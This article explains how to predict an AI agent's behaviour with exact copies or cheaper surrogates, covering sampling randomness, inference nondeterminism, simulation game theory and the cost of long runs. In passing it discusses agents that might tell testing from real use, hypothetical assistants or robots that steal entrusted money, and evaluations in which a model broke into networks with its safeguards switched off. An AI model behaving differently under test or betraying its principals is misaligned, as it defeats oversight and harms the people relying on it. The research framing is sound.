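# Predicting an AI agent with an exact copy or with a cheaper model

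## What are the ways to predict an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as writing software, answering customers or negotiating a price. People who deal with an agent often have reason to predict what it will do. A company wants to know how its agent will behave before customers meet it, and a buyer wants to know whether a seller's agent will take $55 for a bicycle. AI agents can also make such predictions themselves. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points economists to computer science research on games in which agents choose their moves based on predictions of each other's play. The agent being predicted is called the target agent, and whoever predicts its behaviour, by any method, is the predictor.

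Because an AI agent is software, a predictor can in principle run an exact copy of it and observe what the copy does. This takes about as much compute as running the agent itself, so a predictor may prefer a model that needs less.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the network gives each word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. "All" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then samples, meaning it draws one word at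 random according to these probabilities. It adds the word to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, producing the whole answer one token at a time.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score u by the temperature τ before applying softmax, so the probability of word w is exp(u_w/τ) / Σ exp(u_v/τ), where the sum runs over all words v. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95; at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely word, and the same text should then always get the same continuation. At higher temperatures the best possible forecast is itself a probability, for example a 70% chance that the seller's agent takes $55.

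Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop", and the software developer Simon Willison adds that they do this to achieve a goal. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing a request, such as a web search or a message to another agent. The surrounding program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. A trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning, actions and observations in one run.

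A model's context is all the input it has at a given step: standing instructions (the system prompt), tool descriptions, documents, and the message history. The context can be long. Jurafsky and Martin put Claude Opus 4's system prompt alone at 1,700 words. It also changes as the agent works. Anthropic describes agents that summarise their history when space runs short, drop old tool results, and keep notes in a file to read later. All of this is part of the target agent, so a predictor that copies the model but not the notes file is predicting a different agent.

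The bicycle sale really happened, in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the company wrote each person's answers into a system prompt for an agent. The agents then traded over the company's chat system without human intervention. One agent posted that it wanted a bike, and a seller's agent replied with a folding one, about ten years old, for around $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent countered with $65, and they agreed on that price. In another version of the market, a smaller model represented the same seller to the same buyer, and the bike sold for $38. Luck in sampling may explain part of that gap, but the company also found a smaller average gap in the same direction across the items it compared. An agent's behavior depends on its model as well as its instructions.

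Suppose that, just before it sends the $55 offer, the buyer's agent knows the seller's instructions and the messages so far. This is a generous assumption, since Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, has Claude assume that a user may be unable to see the instructions of the business that deployed it. The buyer's agent still has to predict what the seller's agent will do in that context.

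### Newcomb's predictor, made concrete

Philosophers have argued about a predictor of this sort since 1969, when Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print. In the problem, you face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Some philosophers would take only the opaque box, because people who do so nearly always leave with a million. Others would take both, because the contents are already settled and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

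Descriptions of predictors usually don't explain how they make their forecasts. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners Dilemma*, described one method, which is to make a replica of the person, put it in a replica of the situation, and see what it does. Nobody can do this for a human being. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, judges that present technology is very far from measuring a brain in enough detail or computing its future thoughts, and adds that quantum physics forbids a perfect duplicate even in principle (the "no-cloning" theorem). Digital computers, however, are designed so that their state can be copied, so a predictor could duplicate an AI agent, run the duplicate on a faster machine, and see its choice before the original had begun to deliberate.

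Neal adds that the agent's surroundings must also be artificial, with no live video from the outside world, for example. For the seller's agent, the surroundings include other buyers, whose messages are not part of its model. A predictor would have to copy or guess those messages too. Anthropic could do this for its whole market, at least loosely, and ran four independent versions of the market at once with instructions from the same people. Sixty-nine human hagglers could not repeat the same week four times without remembering the earlier rounds.

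Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, give a reason to use AI agents instead of imaginary demons in thought experiments about prediction. It is generally easy to run several copies of an AI agent, erase its memory or inspect its code, so the thought experiment can specify how the prediction works. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) formally models an everyday version, in which a tester runs an agent in simulation, possibly several times in a row, and deploys it only if it acted as intended.

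### Must the predictor run the whole agent?

Neal contrasts simulating a person's thoughts in detail with sorting people into categories and using statistical patterns in what each category tends to choose. The second method needs no exotic technology. An exchange under *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, addressed whether the second method could ever replace the first. Aaronson had argued in the post that predicting your choice of boxes is "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it reliably can predict everything else about you and must therefore be running a copy of you. He added that this copy might be the one deliberating.

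Wolfgang, the first commenter on Aaronson's post, doubted that prediction needs complete emulation. Aaronson replied that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict your behaviour. Wolfgang responded that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, which might depend on only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that you could base the choice on any memory or feeling. In his post, for example, the chooser recalls a camp counsellor and some candy bars hidden under a bed, counts 27 letters in the names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Another commenter, Cheshire Cat, objected that people have limited computing power and cannot base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Wolfgang later added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew it and accepted it.

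Aaronson's reply shows that an agent *could* make its choice depend on all of itself, but gives no reason to think that agents ordinarily do. If the seller's agent accepts any offer at or above a floor in its instructions, a predictor needs only that number. If its answer depends on the wording of the offer, or on a thought that happens to arise partway through its reasoning, the predictor may need something very close to the full model. Experiments are needed to find out which of these describes real agents, and therefore how much of the target a predictor has to reproduce.

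### Six predictors and their prices

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice is thinking of handing $100,000 of savings to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. She can first pay $7,000 for a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and learn whether it would steal the money. The paper treats the cost of prediction as a single number, but in practice there is a build cost, a run cost and a wait, and a cheaper model often reduces one of these by increasing another. The predictor pays the build cost once, before the first forecast, for data and training. It pays the run cost at every forecast, mostly for computing. The wait is the time until the forecast arrives, which matters if another buyer is about to bid.

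Predictors can also have different levels of access to the agent's model. The fullest is access to the weights, the numbers (often billions) that are set during training and that the model uses to compute its output. A company that sells access to its model through an API, a channel for sending text in and getting text back, can keep the weights private. It may return output probabilities along with the text, or only the text.

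| Predictor | Access to the target's model | Build | Run | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Weights, or paid use of the same model | None | Same as the target, for each run | About as long as the target takes |
| Compressed copy | Weights | Low | Lower | Usually shorter |
| Distilled student | Output probabilities at best, answers at least | High | Low | Short |
| Extracted imitator | Answers only | High, in queries and training | Low | Short |
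| Different model playing the agent | None | Almost none | Whatever that model costs | Depends on that model |
| Table of past behaviour | Recorded answers | Collecting the record | Almost none | Almost none |

Full emulation means running an exact copy of the agent with the same context. The buyer's agent would give the copy the seller's instructions, tools and message history at the same temperature, send it the $55 offer ten times, and count the acceptances. The buyer does not always need to have the weights. *Claude's Constitution* describes Claude negotiating for one person against another person's agent, which may also be an instance of Claude. In that case, both sides rent the same model. The copy must also be unable to tell the rehearsal from the sale, or unable to act on the difference. Kovařík and colleagues explicitly assume this about Bobble's assistant.

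The other five are surrogates, which stand in for the exact copy and take less computing power to run. A compressed copy keeps the target's own weights but stores them at lower precision or leaves some out. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the compressed model fits on much smaller hardware. If the seller's agent runs on a model whose weights are public, the buyer can download the model, compress it once and ask it the $55 question.

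A distilled student is a smaller network trained to reproduce the target's outputs. The best training data are the target's output probabilities. In the four-word example, they give the student the 0.44 chance of "all" directly, whereas estimating it to within five percentage points from sampled words would take about 380 draws. Building a student takes a lot of compute because the target has to generate the training data and the student has to train on it. For one bicycle sale, this would probably take far more compute than a few runs of the exact copy. A student might be worth building for a trading platform that met the same seller's agent thousands of times a day.

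Outsiders who can only query an agent are limited to an extracted imitator, a model trained on the agent's replies. For example, the buyer's side could approach the seller's agent under many names, make hundreds of offers on bikes and lamps, and train a small model on the offers and replies. Each query takes time or money, and the seller can cut off a customer who sends too many.

A predictor can tell a different model to play the agent, which requires no access to the target's model. The buyer's agent gives the seller's instructions and the conversation to whatever model it has and asks for the seller's next message, or asks only whether the seller would accept. This option is among those that use the least compute only if the stand-in is small or answers briefly. A large model that acts out every step of a long negotiation can use more compute than the target.

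A buyer's agent can predict a seller's agent without a language model by using a table of its past behaviour. An offer of $55 on an asking price of $75 is 73 per cent of the price, so the buyer's agent looks up how often the seller's agent has accepted offers between 70 and 80 per cent. This is Neal's method of categories, applied to an AI agent instead of a person. A new agent has no record to look up. The table also leaves out anything it has no column for, such as the fact that the agent that bought the folding bike made its offer in the voice of a cowboy down on his luck, because its owner had asked it to.

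## Does an exact copy predict exactly?

An exact copy of the seller's agent shows one way the agent might respond to a $55 offer, but the agent may respond differently. At any temperature above zero, the copy and the original make separate random draws, so one may accept the offer when the other refuses it. Computers also round the same sums differently between runs, which occasionally changes a word in the output. The random draws limit how accurate the copy's predictions can be, and this limit is easy to calculate.

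### One run of the copy against the likelier answer

Suppose the seller's agent accepts $55 with probability 0.7. The buyer's agent runs a copy of it once and forecasts that the seller's agent will do what the copy did. The forecast is right if the copy and the seller's agent both accept (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both refuse (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so it is right 58% of the time. For any probability p of accepting, the chance that the forecast is right is p² + (1 − p)².

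Running the copy more times improves the forecast up to a point. If the buyer's agent runs the copy five times and predicts the majority result, it predicts acceptance about 84% of the time and is right about 63% of the time. With many runs, the majority almost always accepts, and the forecast is right 70% of the time. No predictor can do better without knowing something about the target's own random draws. A predictor that already knew the target usually accepts would also be right 70% of the time, without running anything.

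| Chance that the agent accepts | One run of the copy is right | Majority of five runs is right | Naming the likelier answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 63% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

When p is at least one half, a single run falls short of the ceiling by (2p − 1)(1 − p). The shortfall is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when p = 0.75.

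A surrogate that costs less to run can therefore predict the agent better than one run of the exact copy. If it identifies the agent's likelier answer with probability r, it matches the agent with probability 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), which is more than 58% whenever r is above 0.7. For other values of p above one half, the surrogate does better if r is greater than p, because a single run of the copy gives the likelier answer with probability p. If the agent accepts 99% of the time, the surrogate would have to identify the likelier answer more than 99% of the time. Repeated runs of the copy also estimate the 0.7 itself, and a buyer choosing between offers may need that estimate more than a yes or no.

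Setting the copy's temperature to zero doesn't always give the agent's likelier answer. Say the seller's agent opens its reply with "Sure" 25% of the time, "Deal" 25%, "Okay" 20% and "No" 30%. It accepts 70% of the time, but at temperature zero it always opens with "No". Lowering the temperature can also change how well an agent performs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. In one set-up, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero.

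The same experiment suggests how often real agents' results vary between attempts at the same task. Using a different set of tools, DeepSWE-preview succeeded in all five attempts on 15.5% of the tasks, failed in all five on 47.1%, and had mixed results on the remaining 37%. The share with mixed results was 27% for Devstral-2, a stronger model that ran at a temperature of 0.2. An exact copy is therefore a good guide to success or failure on most of these tasks, but is unreliable on the rest.

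Medical agents show a similar pattern. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reports on repeated runs of clinical agents built on a Qwen and a Llama model. In three of four test conditions, runs typically first differed at the first action. Different steps sometimes led to the same medical orders. But in 26 groups of repeated runs with the Llama model, some runs placed an order and others placed none, mostly because the agent had declared itself finished. Differences in the agents' steps, orders and reported answers all became more common as the temperature rose.

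### Why runs differ at temperature zero

Two runs at temperature zero should match word for word, but on ordinary servers they often do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

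The differences start with rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, because 1,004 is rounded down, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, often in a 16-bit format called BF16 that keeps fewer than three significant digits, so the order of addition affects the scores it gives to words.

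The order changes because a server processes many customers' requests in a batch. To save time, it splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Another user's request can therefore change the answer about Feynman, even though no information passes between the two requests. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that in models that send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, the other requests can also affect which sub-networks process a token.

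Researchers disagree about part of this explanation. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this as the main cause, because multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip gave identical results. This is good news for a predictor with its own hardware, since it can control the batch size.

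Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding can change a model's answers. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature zero under 12 conditions that differed only in hardware and batch size, combining two types of graphics chip (GPU), two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. More than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems differed somewhere between conditions with BF16, compared with 2.2% with the 32-bit format FP32. The same model's score on a 30-problem competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16, or just under three problems, and zero in FP32. Models that answered without long reasoning varied less, with standard deviations below 2 points on the same competition.

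Rounding matters most where the model is nearly undecided. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, tracked token probabilities in four models on four types of chip. Rounding changed probabilities by similar amounts if they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and by much less if they were near 0 or 1. They suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how fragile an answer is, because its token probabilities show where the model was nearly undecided. For a predictor, that would take far less computation than running the copy repeatedly.

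How much this reduces a forecast's accuracy depends on what the predictor wants to know. In the Feynman experiment, two runs chosen at random would give the same answer ("Queens" or "New York City") 98.4% of the time, by the same formula as before. They would produce the same full text at most 7.8% of the time, because the most common of the 80 texts appeared only 78 times in 1,000.

### How one word redirects a run

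An example from Yuan and colleagues shows how two runs can diverge. In one run, the model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, under different conditions, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the first run therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have". Each later word was then predicted from a different text, so the runs could keep differing even without further rounding errors.

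When two runs of an agent produce different text, the difference can also change what its tools return. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two temperature-zero runs of Qwen3-32B on a task in Django, a widely used web framework. The agent had to add a method to Django's Paginator class. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, but at the 94th, one began planning to search for Paginator and the other began planning to look at the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file and the second searched a whole directory, so their tools returned different results. Working from those results, the first run put the new method in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

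Such flips are rare per token. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-weight Llama model one at a time, then repeated them on a server with changing batch sizes. Each answer was 512 tokens long. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end, but after the first mismatch most had almost no further run of matching tokens. This comparison is strict because it goes position by position. One extra word shifts everything after it, and two answers can both be acceptances even if they are worded differently.

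Coding agents diverged sooner. In one set-up, Bjarnason and colleagues found that half of DeepSWE-preview's pairs of runs had diverged by token 5 at a temperature of 1.0, and by token 56 at zero. A temperature of zero also did not reliably make results more consistent. The study's largest gain from retrying, 24.9 percentage points between one attempt and five, came at temperature zero. Some of this variation may come from the tools and their timing as well as from rounding.

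### Sharing the random draws and the arithmetic

Removing the rounding differences helps little if the copy still makes its own random draws. If rounding moves the original's chance of accepting from 70% to 71% while the copy's stays at 70%, one run of the copy matches the original 58.4% of the time instead of 58%. To do much better, the copy needs the same random draws as the original.

Computers make this possible because they usually generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Karvonen and colleagues describe a common way for language models to choose words using these numbers. For each word, the program multiplies a new random number by the temperature and adds the result to the word's raw score. It then picks the word with the highest total. In the earlier example, "all" scored 1.2 and "the" scored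 0.9. At a temperature of 1, random numbers of 0.2 and 0.8 would bring them to 1.4 and 1.7, so the program would pick "the". A copy with the same seed gets the same random numbers, so it would also pick "the". Rounding differences could change the choice if two totals were nearly equal.

Karvonen and colleagues checked the output of one server against another using a shared seed and found that more than 98% of tokens matched. Their check supplied the original text at every step, so a mismatch could not affect later tokens, but a predictor would not have that text. If each token matched with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a copy would reproduce 50 tokens in a row only about 36% of the time. Long exact matches would be more common than that if mismatches cluster where the choice between tokens is close, as they probably do.

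An exact copy can match the original perfectly on a computer that handles one request at a time. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool that reruns an agent's steps to find out which one caused a failure. A local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly. Outputs from models on shared servers vary even at temperature zero, and users may not be able to set a temperature at all for some leading models, so the tool reports how often the replayed actions match. Shah gives no match rate for these models. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) also reports, from earlier research, that local models can repeat their outputs exactly if the user controls the seed, batch size and sampling settings, while commercial services often add variation.

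Shared servers can be made repeatable, but this slows them down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the programs that do the sums so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in the serving program SGLang. Gond and colleagues found that this mode produced 24–36% fewer tokens per second when the server worked through large sets of requests. In another test, one request that needed exact repeatability slowed the ten others in its batch, and total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

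*LLM-42*'s own method generates tokens at full speed, then replays them in groups of a fixed size and redoes everything after the first mismatch. It redid at most 11% of tokens in the large-set tests and produced 911 tokens per second in the test with 11 requests. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but compute in 32. This kept divergence below 3.4% on the mathematics problems and used 34% less memory than using 32 bits throughout.

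A company that rehearses its own agent can choose the seed, the chips and the software version, and use the same ones when a customer arrives. The buyer's agent usually cannot match these conditions, even if it rents the same model as the seller's agent, because it would also need the seed the seller's agent will use and a server that rounds numbers the same way.

### When the agent randomises on purpose

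An agent's randomness can also be deliberate. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors for its owner, Bob. Alice can pay to simulate the robot. If she can predict its random draws, she learns its next move and wins every time. Otherwise, she learns only that it plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help her.

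The main example is about trust. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob each gain $20,000, and if it steals, Bob gets her $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before she decides. If the simulation reveals the robot's actual move, the game has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone) in which both do better than if Alice refused to lend.

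That equilibrium disappears when simulation reveals only the robot's probabilities. If the robot cooperates with probability p, Alice's expected gain from trusting it is 20p − 100(1 − p) thousand dollars, which is positive when p is above 83.3%. Bob can therefore send a robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time. Having already paid for the simulation, Alice will still trust the robot, but her expected gain is only $200, a tenth of what the simulation cost, so she does better not to simulate. If she doesn't simulate, Bob's best robot is one that always steals, so she walks away.

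Kovařík and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their result covers a simulated player that sees the other's move before choosing its own and never picks a response when another would be better for both. Letting the other player learn its probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both. A seller's agent that reads an offer before answering is in this position, at least if its owner designed it with simulation in mind. The buyer might still gain from a forecast in a particular sale.

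Simulation can help when Alice has a safer option that the robot cannot distinguish from full trust. Suppose she can trust it partially, gaining $10,000 if it cooperates and losing $25,000 if it steals. Bob would rather send a robot that mostly cooperates and have Alice trust it fully, but she chooses full trust over partial trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88% of the time. At that rate she expects to gain about $5,900, enough to cover the $2,000. In equilibrium, Bob mostly sends a robot that cooperates 88% of the time and occasionally sends one that always steals. Alice sometimes simulates the robot to detect the one that always steals, and sometimes trusts partially without simulating. Another theorem gives conditions under which simulation also helps players who must coordinate on a plan as well as trust each other.

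These results assume that Alice learns the robot's probabilities exactly. If she had to estimate them by running a copy, she would need about 5,300 runs to measure an 83.5% cooperation rate to within one percentage point. The paper leaves simulation by repeated sampling to future work.

Unpredictable draws can also make cooperation possible. In another of the paper's examples, Bob keeps his profits in an account with a password. If Alice could predict the password, she would take the money, so Bob would refuse to deal with her. They can do business if he can randomly generate a password she cannot predict.

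*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proves a "folk theorem" for programs that simulate each other and share a source of randomness, meaning that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Without shared randomness, the range is narrower, and these programs cannot reach every outcome that Moshe Tennenholtz had shown to be possible for programs that read each other's code.

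## What does it cost to simulate a long run?

The buyer's agent runs the copy for one step to predict a single reply from the seller's agent. If the instructions and messages come to 3,000 tokens and the reply, including its reasoning, to 300, one run on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, costs less than 4 cents. But many agents take dozens or hundreds of steps before they do what the predictor wants to know about. A copy has to take those steps too, and the cost of running it grows faster than the number of steps.

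### Adding up the cost of a trajectory

Companies that rent out language models charge by the token, and charge more for output than for input. To get the total, OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens of each type by the price for that type and adds the results. Tools and the environment can cost money too, so a simulated run of n steps costs

Σ (I_t × p_in + O_t × p_out + K_t), summed over steps t = 1 to n.

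I_t and O_t are the numbers of input and output tokens at step t, and p_in and p_out are their prices. K_t is the cost of tools and the environment at that step. It may be a fraction of a cent for an agent that edits files on a rented computer. Other tools cost more. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a fee per call for search and computer use.

The input grows quickly because a language model keeps no memory between requests. At every step, the surrounding program resends the whole context, including everything the agent has written and every tool result so far. If the context starts at S tokens and each step adds d tokens, the model processes S + (t − 1)d tokens at step t. Over n steps, it processes nS + d × n(n − 1)/2 tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

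Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents and works for 40 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets 1,500 back from its tools. At the last step it reads 88,000 tokens. Over the whole run it writes 20,000 tokens and reads 1.96 million, although only 88,000 of those it reads are new. If the run lasted 80 steps, it would read 7.12 million, or 3.6 times as many.

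ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 40-step run costs $15.68 for input and $0.80 for output, or $16.48 in total.

Caching makes this much cheaper. The provider stores its work on text it has already processed, and if the next request begins with the same text, that text costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8. Storing new text for 30 minutes costs $10 per million tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. If that charge replaces the usual $8, the agent pays $0.88 for its 88,000 new tokens, $0.75 to reread old ones and $0.80 for output. The total is $2.43, about 15% of the price without caching.

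GPT-6.2 Sol is the cheaper model that OpenAI recommends for everyday work. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, but *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists input, cached input and output at exactly a quarter of Astra's prices. The table also puts the cost of storing text at a quarter of Astra's, but this is an assumption.

| Length of run | Tokens read | Astra, no caching | Astra, caching | Sol, no caching | Sol, caching |
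|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 1.96 million | $16.48 | $2.43 | $4.12 | $0.61 |
| 80 steps | 7.12 million | $58.56 | $6.06 | $14.64 | $1.52 |

With caching, the cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of steps, but each reread token costs a twentieth as much. Rereading makes up 31% of Astra's cached bill at 40 steps and 46% at 80. In this example, the context would pass 272,000 tokens at step 133, and from then on OpenAI would charge double for input and 1.5 times as much for output.

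If an agent summarises its history to keep its context below a fixed size, its total input grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But the summary changes the text, so the provider has to process everything after the change again at full price. The provider also has to reprocess text at full price when a tool runs for more than 30 minutes, because the stored text expires. The agent's owner can avoid this by paying $20 per million tokens to keep the text for 12 hours.

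A predictor that already has the record of the first 39 steps can skip them and run only the fortieth. Ten runs of that step cost $7.24 on Astra without caching. With caching, the first run stores the 88,000 tokens and the other nine reread them, so all ten cost about $1.40. Ten runs from the beginning would cost about $24.

### What long runs have cost in practice

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the token use of agents built on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent attempted 500 software-repair tasks, four times each. On average, a task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding puzzle that a model answers in one go, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Most of the extra tokens were input. When the context grows steadily, total input grows with the square of the number of steps,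 which is slower than the exponential growth the researchers describe.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading cached text was the largest expense at every stage, from planning to final checks. By contrast, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports that in 2,700 runs of the model Kimi K3, output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, and fresh input was another 13% of the cost. Smékal notes that this breakdown depends on the provider's prices and on how much of the input comes from the cache. The number of steps still tracked total cost closely, with a correlation of 0.95 between their logarithms across 2,390 successful runs.

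The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents on standard sets of tasks, gives a wider range of prices. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, puts the cost of its 242 agent runs at about $46,000. A "run" here means that one agent attempted a whole set of tasks, typically once each, so the average of $190 paid for dozens or hundreds of trajectories. The cost per task varied widely with the model and with the software around it:

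| Set of tasks | Type of work | Median cost per task | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | $0.44 | $0.01–$3.61 |
| GAIA | General assistance | $0.85 | $0.05–$17.14 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | $0.92 | $0.02–$5.37 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | $3.26 | $0.08–$32.00 |

Some of these figures may be too high for a predictor that uses caching, since Ndzomga's $2,829 for the most expensive GAIA run is the cost before any savings from caching. But taking the majority result of five runs costs five times as much as one run, or $2.20 for a customer-service agent at the median price.

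Much longer runs come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest network so far, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With its cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. The earlier GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours. Ten runs to predict how GPT-6.2 Astra would attack a similar network would probably cost roughly $1,700.

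### How much the cost varies between runs

Bai and colleagues report that one run of a task can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. Smékal reports a 1.34-fold spread in cost between repeated runs, but the two figures are not directly comparable.

The 30-fold difference is the most extreme case. For a typical task, the most expensive of an agent's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Smékal's 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation, which measures how far runs usually fall from the median. If costs follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve after taking logarithms), about two-thirds of runs cost between the median divided by 1.34 and the median multiplied by 1.34, or between 75 cents and $1.34 if the median is $1. The most expensive of four such runs would cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the twofold difference that Bai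 and colleagues found.

The same bell curve would almost never produce a 30-fold difference, which would span nearly 12 standard deviations. Some of Bai and colleagues' runs must therefore have varied far more than Smékal's typical ones. Bai and colleagues had many more chances to see an extreme case, because they used 4,000 combinations of task and model, while Smékal used five tasks and one model. Their tasks were also harder for the agents. All eight models failed the same 100 of the 500 tasks, while Kimi K3 solved each of Smékal's five at least 86% of the time. Models generally used more tokens on the tasks they all failed than on those they all solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. In the more expensive runs of a task, agents also went back to view and edit the same files much more often, with little or no gain in accuracy.

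A predictor that simulates an agent on work it can do should therefore budget for about twice the cost of a cheap run. If the agent may get stuck, a few runs could cost many times more. A spending limit, such as a maximum number of steps, caps that cost but can distort the forecast. Smékal at first stopped runs after 60 steps, which cut off 112 of them. With a limit of 120 steps, 108 of those 112 finished successfully. In most of the runs that the lower limit cut off, the agent had a sparse description of the task.

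Sparse task descriptions also made runs more expensive. When Smékal cut each full description down to a short account of what the user needed, the average cost rose by 30%, with increases from 13% to 115% across tasks. A predictor that shortens the target's instructions before giving them to its copy may therefore pay more for a worse forecast.

The predictor has to decide whether the stakes justify a run before it knows what the run will cost. Asking the agent for an estimate doesn't help much. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the software, then asked how many tokens repairing it would take. The correlation between estimated and actual use was never above 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. The estimate itself cost less than 6% as much as the task for GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much as the task for two older Claude models.

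A cheap trial run gives a better estimate. Smékal's method uses four tasks to learn how cost changes with the description and with the amount of reasoning the model does. It then runs a fifth task once, at the lowest reasoning setting, to estimate that task's cost in all the other settings. The trial cost 11 cents and cut the median error from 161% to 36%. Nine more trials reduced it only to 25%. Five coding tasks are a small sample, but a company that rehearses the same agent every week could easily collect more data.

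### How long the copy takes

An agent usually needs the result of one step before it can choose the next, so the steps of a run happen in sequence. Suppose that in each of the 40 steps, the model takes 10 seconds to write 500 tokens and a tool takes 5 seconds to respond. The run then takes 10 minutes. With enough money, a predictor can run ten copies at the same time, but it still has to wait 10 minutes for a typical copy. If running times vary as much as costs did in Smékal's experiment, the slowest of the ten takes about 1.6 times as long, or 16 minutes.

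Paying more can make a single run somewhat faster. TrustList prices OpenAI's fast mode at twice the standard rate and the faster Ultrafast mode at three times, rising to six times in March 2027. Neither mode makes the tools respond sooner, so the 10-minute run would take 6 minutes 40 seconds if the model wrote twice as fast, and still 3 minutes 20 seconds if it wrote instantly.

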